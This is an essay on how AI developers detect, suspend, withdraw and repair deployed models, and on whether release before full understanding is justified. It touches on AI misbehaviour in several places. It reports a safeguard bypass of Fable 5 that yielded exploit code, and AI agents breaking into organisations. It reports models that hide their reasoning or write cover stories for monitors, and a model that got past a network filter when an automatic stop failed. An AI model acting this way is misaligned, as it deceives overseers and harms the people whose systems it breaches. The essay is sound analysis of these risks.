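The choice of remedy mostly affects how long it takes to apply the fix, which is often the shortest part of the response. In early August 2025, users began to complain about the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three bugs in the company's infrastructure. One lasted from 5 August to 4 September, according to a company notice that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. Because users complained early, diagnosis probably took most of that month. According to Index.vn, a small site, three overlapping faults made Claude Code perform poorly for 47 days in spring 2026, and Anthropic's staff could not at first reproduce them.

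In Grok's case, the delay probably came from deciding to act, since the images were public from the start. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at about 3 million images of men, women and children over 11 days. About 23,000 of these probably showed minors, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026). Both totals are extrapolations, and the higher one also counts images that users made from text alone, without a photograph of a real person. If that total is right, each day of delay led to about 270,000 more images on average.

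If 100 million people each asked a chatbot five questions a day, and one answer in 100,000 were dangerous, the chatbot would give 5,000 dangerous answers a day.

dangerous answers = users × questions per day × failure rate × days

If a fault produces 5,000 dangerous answers a day and takes four days to detect, three to diagnose, two to decide on and one to repair, it lasts ten days and produces 50,000 dangerous answers. These reach almost 50,000 different people if the fault occurs at random. If it mostly affects people in a particular situation, such as a mental health crisis, the answers reach fewer people, but some of them repeatedly.

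| What the company does differently | Days the fault lasts | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 50,000 |
| Repairs the fault instantly once it has decided | 9 | 45,000 |
| Notices the fault after one day instead of four | 7 | 35,000 |
| Suspends the chatbot as soon as it notices | 4 | 20,000 |

In this example, noticing the fault sooner helps three times as much as repairing it instantly. But rare faults are hard to notice. If one affected user in a thousand complained, the company would get five complaints a day about this fault, mixed in with complaints about other things.

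Suspending the chatbot at once looks best in the table, but users lose 99,999 other answers for every dangerous one it prevents. A company should probably accept that loss if the dangerous answers are working instructions for a biological weapon. If they are wrong opening hours for a pharmacy, it should keep the chatbot running while it looks for the cause.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government forced such a suspension in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. The company received an export control order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign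 employees. The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, from a Russian technology site, says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it couldn't carry out the narrower suspension the government had asked for. Instead, it switched off both models for everyone, which it could do quickly.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model tested could produce the same demonstration, including several older and weaker ones.

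If that is right, the suspension took very little away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government's letter gave no specifics about its concern, so outsiders had no official technical case to compare with the company's. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow weakness, and argued that the same standard would halt almost all new releases by the leading companies.

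The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) points out that the underlying model had not changed. Anthropic had trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The company also promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

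Anthropic admits that the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. A group called BridgeMind reran its own tests and reported that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 because so many tasks went to the older model. Nobody has independently verified those results, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*.

The suspension was fast because the government ordered it before doing most of the diagnosis. The company and the government then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence.

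### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and chose to remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, with no transition period. One aim was to spare users a confusing menu of models (Willison, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, 2025). Many users protested, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. By 12 August, all paying users could choose it again. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), Altman later called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on in their work.

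*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 13 per cent described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27 per cent described an emotional attachment to it. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its loss without notice a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, while ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so they can't show how common such dependence or attachment was.

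OpenAI had a safety reason to want people off GPT-4o, although it didn't present the withdrawal as a safety measure. Shortly before the withdrawal, it had admitted that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Some of the people who fought hardest to keep GPT-4o may therefore have been among those it was most likely to harm. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) includes one researcher's warning that such attachment is itself a safety concern, because it can lead users to oppose a model's retirement.

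In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) argues that attachment to an AI system shortens the time companies and regulators have to change it without a severe backlash. His evidence is 150 posts from the first 48 hours, which show that some people were upset but can't show when that time would end.

OpenAI's later actions suggest that it could still withdraw GPT-4o, though doing so had become harder. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI could therefore remove GPT-4o from the riskiest conversations without withdrawing it entirely.

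On 13 February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, this time with two weeks' notice. It justified this partly by saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026). Of the 800 million weekly users in October 2025, that would be about 800,000 people. Some of them begged Altman to keep the model (Fortune, 2026), but OpenAI went ahead.

OpenAI now seems to treat such protests as routine. It has given two weeks' notice that GPT-5.6 will leave ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, and users are complaining again, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*. If a company discovered a serious fault in a model that people relied on every day, two weeks would be too long to wait. It would have to choose between leaving the fault in place and shocking users with a sudden withdrawal, as happened in August 2025.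 OpenAI quickly reversed its flattering update, which suggests that it would act, though users had had only a few days to get used to that version.

### Products that other companies build

Many people use a hosted model through another company's product, such as a bank's app, which sends their questions to the developer through the developer's API. A fix to ChatGPT may not reach these users. For example, if OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT's standing instructions, the bank's assistant keeps the instructions the bank wrote.

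Withdrawals can also leave these products unaffected. GPT-4o stayed available through the API in August 2025 and, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, again when it was retired from ChatGPT in February 2026. That month OpenAI did remove an API version that had followed the updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but it kept a fixed version from November 2024, according to Wu. Companies have good reason to prefer fixed versions, because updates to the model won't unexpectedly change how their products behave. But a fixed version also keeps its faults, which remain in a company's product until the company switches to another version.

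A suspension reaches everybody. Customers who used Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft lost it too, and waited longer to get it back than Anthropic's direct customers. A bank that had built its assistant on Fable 5 alone would have been without it that weekend. The bank could protect itself by keeping a second model ready, but it would have to test its product with both. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, also tells companies to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality.

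Developers have a harder time detecting problems when people use their model through another company's product. If a bank offers the model to its customers, for example, the bank receives the complaints, and it may not want the developer to store those customers' conversations. Anthropic requires its own customers to let it keep data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can study attacks on the safeguards, and says that this requirement hurts its relations with them.

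### Which abilities survive release

After releasing a model's weights openly, the developer can't recall the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reports one toolmaker's claim that people have made more than 3,500 versions with the safeguards removed and downloaded them 13 million times. The developer can publish a better version, but nobody has to switch to it.

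The table shows how far the developer keeps each of the five abilities that make up control.

| Ability | Hosted chatbot | Hosted agent | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | Partly, and better as records of use build up | Less well, because results also depend on the websites and accounts it uses | Poorly, since holders can change the model |
| Direct | Mostly, through instructions and filters | Mostly, through instructions, filters and permissions | No |
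| Observe | Yes, where customers allow records | Its commands, but not all their effects elsewhere | No |
| Stop | Yes, within hours | Yes, but perhaps too late | No |
| Correct | Yes, in days or weeks | Future behaviour, but often not completed actions | Only in new versions |

A hosted chatbot remains largely under its developer's control after release, provided the developer notices faults and is willing to act on them. Someone who holds a copy of an open-weight model can still direct it and switch it off, but the developer can no longer control that copy and has only a weak ability to predict what it will do.

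Hosted agents are harder to judge than chatbots. The developer has the same switches, but an agent can do a lot of damage before the developer uses them. When the automatic stop failed in OpenAI's training run of 20 September, engineers needed two and a half hours to end the run by hand. A chatbot that gives bad advice for that long may do little harm if its users check the advice before acting on it. An agent with access to a company's email could send thousands of messages in that time, and the developer couldn't recall them by switching it off.

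## Whether release before full understanding can be justified

A developer can't always undo what an agent has done, so a promise of quick repairs doesn't justify every release. Some critics propose a simpler rule, that companies never release a system they don't fully understand. Nobody fully understands any large language model, so this rule would forbid all of them, including those that mostly help people write letters. Whether the rule is too strict depends on what "understand" means.

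### Three kinds of understanding

Understanding a system can mean knowing how it usually behaves, being able to forecast what it will do in new situations, or knowing what inside it causes its behaviour. People can have one of these without the others. For example, they used tide tables to forecast high water centuries before Isaac Newton explained the tides by gravity. But those tables were useless for a harbour where nobody had kept records, and knowledge of causes helps most in such cases.

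Developers know a good deal about how their released chatbots usually behave, because they have test results and records of use, but they know very little about the internal causes of that behavior. They can forecast behavior to a limited extent. OpenAI's replays of old conversations usually predicted whether a problem would get better or worse, though some of the predicted rates were far off.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, admitted in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that when a system summarises a financial document, its developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level," why it chooses certain words over others. He considered this lack of understanding almost unprecedented in the history of technology.

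Amodei worried mainly that developers who don't know what causes a harmful behaviour can't predict when it will appear, so they struggle to rule it out. They can question the model to look for deception, but he compared this to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him.

### Looking inside a model

Researchers who study the inside of a model start with its neurons, the small units that pass numbers to one another. In early image models, some neurons each stood for one thing, such as a car or a wheel. In language models, most neurons respond to many unrelated words and ideas because the model has more concepts to store than neurons. It therefore represents each concept with a combination of neurons, and each neuron is part of many combinations.

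To separate them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's internal activity at a given moment as a sum:

activity ≈ strength₁ × feature₁ + strength₂ × feature₂ + …

The training penalises sums that are inaccurate or use many features at once, so nearly all the strengths end up at zero. Researchers then look at which texts switch a feature on. One feature Anthropic found stands for music that expresses discontent.

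Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the researchers had found about 3 per cent at most. The researchers can also trace how features act on one another. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and the features for Texas and "capital" together activate one for Austin.

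A company deciding on a release needs to know whether the model has a dangerous fault. Amodei describes an exercise that came close to testing for this, in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of tools for reading the model's internals. But those teams already knew that the model had a fault, which a developer doesn't know before a release.

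Amodei hopes that developers will eventually give each model something like a brain scan before release. In 2025, Anthropic's goal was for such methods to reliably detect most problems by 2027. Amodei himself was more cautious, betting that reliable diagnosis of very advanced AI would be possible by some point between 2030 and 2035.

By late 2026 these methods seem to have supplemented other tests. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, they helped estimate how often the model acted on a belief that it was being tested. In September 2026, Amodei still listed interpretability among the things companies needed more time for, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

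Companies have relied more on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which is much easier to read but may not stay useful. Mills's sources in *AI employees sound alarm* (2026) say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely, or write a "cover story" to satisfy whoever is monitoring them.

### Medicines and aircraft

Regulators approve medicines without knowing how they work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about its mechanism. The FDA mainly wants trial evidence of how a medicine usually behaves, showing that it helps and that its harms are acceptable.

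Drug trials miss rare harms for the same reason that AI tests do. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, it could still affect one patient in a thousand, so doctors and regulators keep watching for harms after approval. In 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because a trial had shown that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The drug had been approved five years earlier, and millions of people had taken it.

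Medicine shows that a society can reasonably accept a product when nobody knows how it works internally, but regulators require a great deal of other evidence first. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. If ChatGPT had started such a process on the day it was released, it would finish between November 2029 and November 2030.

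The comparison also makes AI companies look better than they should. Unlike a pill, an AI model can recognise that it is being tested and behave better. It can also acquire new uses when somebody writes new software around it, as GPT-6 Astra did when OpenAI built its always-on dots on the model. A new medicine doesn't reach a billion people in its first few years, so doctors have more time to notice a side effect before most patients have taken it.

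AI developers have some advantages over drug companies, though. They can test a model thousands of times without risking anyone's health, as long as the test environment contains it. They can also change a hosted model within hours, whereas a drug company has to reach everyone who already has the drug at home.

Aircraft makers know much more about the causes of failures than AI developers do. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators found that software had pushed the noses down because of wrong readings from a single sensor. Engineers could find that software and rewrite it. When a language model gives dangerous advice, there is no equivalent section of code for engineers to look up.

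Amodei nevertheless considers aviation regulation a good pattern for AI law. He wants qualified outsiders to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government body could then block or reverse a release. That body would have an aviation regulator's authority but not its knowledge, because the examiners would still be judging the models mainly by their behaviour.

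Aviation relies partly on backup safeguards, which don't require much knowledge of what causes failures. A former OpenAI safety employee, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, wants Silicon Valley to bring in experts from aviation and nuclear engineering so that "no single machine failure or human error would result in tragedy". When OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September 2026, a second, separate one might have helped, even if nobody knew why the model had got past the network filter.

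Full understanding is therefore too strict a condition for releasing AI in general, and it makes more sense to require greater understanding as the possible harm grows. For a chatbot that helps with homework, knowing how often it gets things wrong is probably enough. For an agent with access to a company's bank account, the developer should also be able to forecast what it will do in unfamiliar situations, or limit its permissions so that a wrong forecast does little harm. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, the developer would have to understand the causes well enough to rule that failure out, or keep the dangerous ability out of people's reach.

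In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how AI systems work once those systems are much more capable and independent. He thought such systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before the methods for understanding them were ready, but he didn't argue that Anthropic should withdraw its products.

### The case for releasing in steps

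OpenAI's main defence of releasing systems it doesn't fully understand is iterative deployment, which means releasing them in stages to learn from their use. The policy goes back to GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and false news. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

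In a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI turned this into a general argument for letting society meet more powerful AI gradually. The argument needs at least four premises:

1. Public use reveals faults that tests miss.
2. The harms done by early systems are small and reversible.
3. Society adapts to each system before a stronger one arrives.
4. Developers repair faults faster than the faults spread.

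Public use reveals faults that tests miss, as it did with ChatGPT's flattery in 2025. Anthropic concedes in its release notes for Claude Sonnet 5.5 that no set of evaluations reliably catches every way a model can fail, according to *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. But people discover these faults by suffering from them. Defenders of early release can reply that there is often no other way, since testers can't think of everything that customers will try.

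But this reply justifies a small preview better than a release to a billion people. By the rule of three, people have to use a system about 3/p times to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting a fault that occurs in a share p of uses. Suppose 10,000 volunteers each ask five questions a day, and somebody notices every failure:

| Fault occurs once in | Uses needed | Time with 10,000 volunteers |
|---|---|---|
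| 100,000 uses | 300,000 | 6 days |
| 1 million uses | 3 million | 60 days |
| 1 billion uses | 3 billion | 164 years |

A company needs a mass release only to find the rarest faults. Finding a fault that rare matters little if it is harmless, and if it is catastrophic, waiting for it to happen to somebody is a terrible way to find it. A mass release does have the advantage of reaching unusual people who may not volunteer for a preview, such as those in a mental health crisis.

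Most harms from early systems have been small, at least when measured in money. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the Hugging Face breach hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But some harms have been irreversible, because nobody can recall a sexualised picture that thousands of people have saved. Harms also stop being small and reversible once systems are strong enough. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better behaved group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and that the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

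OpenAI could answer that it never meant the policy to be permanent. In a 2023 essay, it said it would significantly change its deployment plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. But someone has to notice the shift before the first very large accident, and the company would be relying on the same tests whose gaps made public use seem necessary.

OpenAI's own evidence on whether society adapts to AI is mixed. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to be mistaken for a human in conversation, and that daily life went on. This might show that people adapted easily. But the same text says that most of the world still thinks of AI as chatbots and better search, although it can do much more. This suggests that many people haven't noticed the change, and so haven't adapted to it.

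Lawmakers adapt even more slowly. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act, while AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies in about four. But holding models back wouldn't necessarily make lawmakers act faster. According to Amodei, many policymakers became more willing to act in 2026, after models such as Claude Mythos Preview had made the cybersecurity risks undeniable. Before that, he found it hard to persuade most of them that AI was different from the latest consumer app.

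Developers can often repair faults in a hosted chatbot faster than the faults spread, but they can't do so in published weights and perhaps not in an agent. Speed matters more when attackers share what they find. If the number of people who know a way round a safeguard doubles every day and the repair takes ten days, about a thousand times as many people will know it by the time it is fixed. Developers can slow the spread by banning accounts or by limiting what a new system may do in its first weeks.

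Even if all four premises are true, a company must still act on what it learns and leave itself enough time to do so. The staged release of GPT-2 took nine months. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned to go from a few selected organisations to its paying customers within days, which is hardly enough time to learn from one step before taking the next. A company that only wanted to earn money sooner would also release quickly and fix things later, so outsiders can't tell a company's motive from the policy alone.

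Another argument for release, which doesn't depend on these premises, is that delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as Amodei expects, many people could die because of a long delay. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says people will also need powerful AI to protect them from other AI, for example by securing infrastructure and stopping rogue agents in real time. In the passage quoted by Willison (2026), he calls this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but warns against using it as an excuse for recklessness.

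These are good reasons not to wait for full understanding, which might take decades. They are much weaker reasons not to give testers another month to finish, unless the model is urgently needed before then. Developers could also give medical researchers and network defenders early access to a new model.

### People who never agreed to take part

Someone who accepts the whole case for iterative deployment could still object that users and bystanders never agreed to it. A volunteer in a drug trial reads about the known risks, signs a form and can leave, whereas a ChatGPT user accepts terms of service that few people read. Even a careful reader couldn't learn from those terms how often the system will fail in her situation, because the developer doesn't know either.

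Users can stop using a product, but Hugging Face and Services Australia had no such choice when OpenAI's agents broke in, and neither did the women whose photographs Grok's users altered. The objection that they never consented doesn't depend on how much harm was done, just as a surgeon who operates without asking wrongs the patient even if the operation goes well.

But requiring every bystander to agree individually can't be right. Pedestrians never consented to cars, and if each of them had a veto, no city could run buses. Societies usually decide about such risks collectively. A parliament makes the rules, an authority enforces them, and injured people can claim compensation. For this to count as consent, the public needs a real chance to decide and enough information to do so. In the United States it has had little of either. Federal testing before release is voluntary, and the rules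 for it were still secret a week after Astra's rollout began.

Amodei accepts part of this objection. He writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and gives time for public debate as one reason to slow down. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports with approval that Amodei also wants AI companies to pay for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. Compensation doesn't replace consent, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, but it would help a firm whose network an agent had broken into.

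Companies could also ask for users' consent more often. OpenAI switched dots on by default for enterprise customers. If it had left them off until somebody turned them on, customers would have used the product less, but the people who turned them on would have chosen to do so.

### Whether the strongest models should stay inside

In autumn 2026 the dispute over release turned to models the public had never used. Mills reported on 24 November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some of her sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many of today's safety methods would then stop working.

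Mills' sources are anonymous, and nobody outside the companies knows what share of the staff agrees with them. But the sources have seen models that outside critics have not, and they have little to gain financially from calling their employers' next products unsafe. Employees with direct knowledge of the matter also told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

One proposal under debate is for companies to keep their strongest models in-house. Outsiders would get products for business, science or mathematics that use a model's abilities, but not general access to the model. Elon Musk suggested something similar in September, arguing that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public use, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

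The public could still benefit from a model that isn't released. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can check and use a proof without access to the model. Keeping a model inside the company also prevents most misuse by outsiders.

It does much less about agents that act against their developer's wishes, which seem to worry the employees most. Anthropic doesn't consider a model safe just because it is internal, and told Mills that its responsibility starts in training. The Hugging Face breach and METR's older argument about danger before release both support this view.

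Using models only internally would also lose much of the benefit claimed for iterative deployment, because fewer people would find faults and society couldn't get used to systems it never saw. The companies would have abilities that nobody else had, and they could use them to build even stronger models. AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and the Hugging Face breach are the two developments that convinced Amodei of the need to slow down. A rule that stopped releases but not internal research would do little about either.

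### From limits on release to limits on training

Leaders at both companies have therefore proposed limits that would apply before a model is ready for release. In September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A few days later, Amodei proposed his three steps: outside evaluators working within each company with access similar to an employee's, common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

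Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in instructive ways, so he believes another year or two of study before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, developers had to build fairly dangerous models to learn how to make them safe, but his argument doesn't support releasing them to the public.

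On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a way to measure where the limits should be. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss that developers reduce in training:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely continuations. OpenAI measured its models on code from its own internal collection that it had kept out of training. The losses come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The perplexities assume natural logarithms:

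| Model or range | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to solve open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level of model intelligence that none of them will exceed until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One advance he thinks would be enough is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. According to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he expects AI could bring fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, perhaps faster than safety work can keep up with. He didn't name a first limit or say when it should start, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist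 urges industry limits on AI development*. The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to the plan.

The measure has a serious weakness, which Pachocki partly concedes. A model can become much more capable by learning to reason step by step, without its perplexity falling. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same on OpenAI's own graph. An industry agreement in 2023 not to go far beyond GPT-4's perplexity would have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Scores also depend on the test data and on how a company splits text into pieces, which makes it hard to compare rivals.

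It is also unclear where to put the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. This is a problem for iterative deployment too, because a small change in perplexity might bring a large change in what a model can do. Still, a rough common measure is probably better than none. Publishing these numbers also put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since its competitors can now see how far it has got.

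Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the principles would require companies to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it.

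Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. The company was moving dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 employees were to follow. It would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. A few hours after the essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence should become.

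Six weeks is short compared with the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain in September, but it is a real sacrifice for a company that had gone public on 19 November. Neither company can easily slow down much on its own. President Trump rejected the September proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Democrats' victories in the midterm elections may make American legislation more likely, though Trump still opposes broad restrictions.

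Amodei rejects a full pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In his reply of 2 December, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely or how the company would find out that it couldn't. He also doubts that the proposed tests and audits would force a company to do anything, and reports that the embedded evaluators haven't received the full access the companies promised.

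The objection about stopping seems the most important of these. A company that releases systems before it understands them asks the public to trust that it will recognise when it should stop. It could make that trust easier by stating in advance which test result or kind of incident would make it stop. OpenAI did something like this when it defined the Critical level for hacking, but its own rules let it release Astra once it judged the safeguards good enough.
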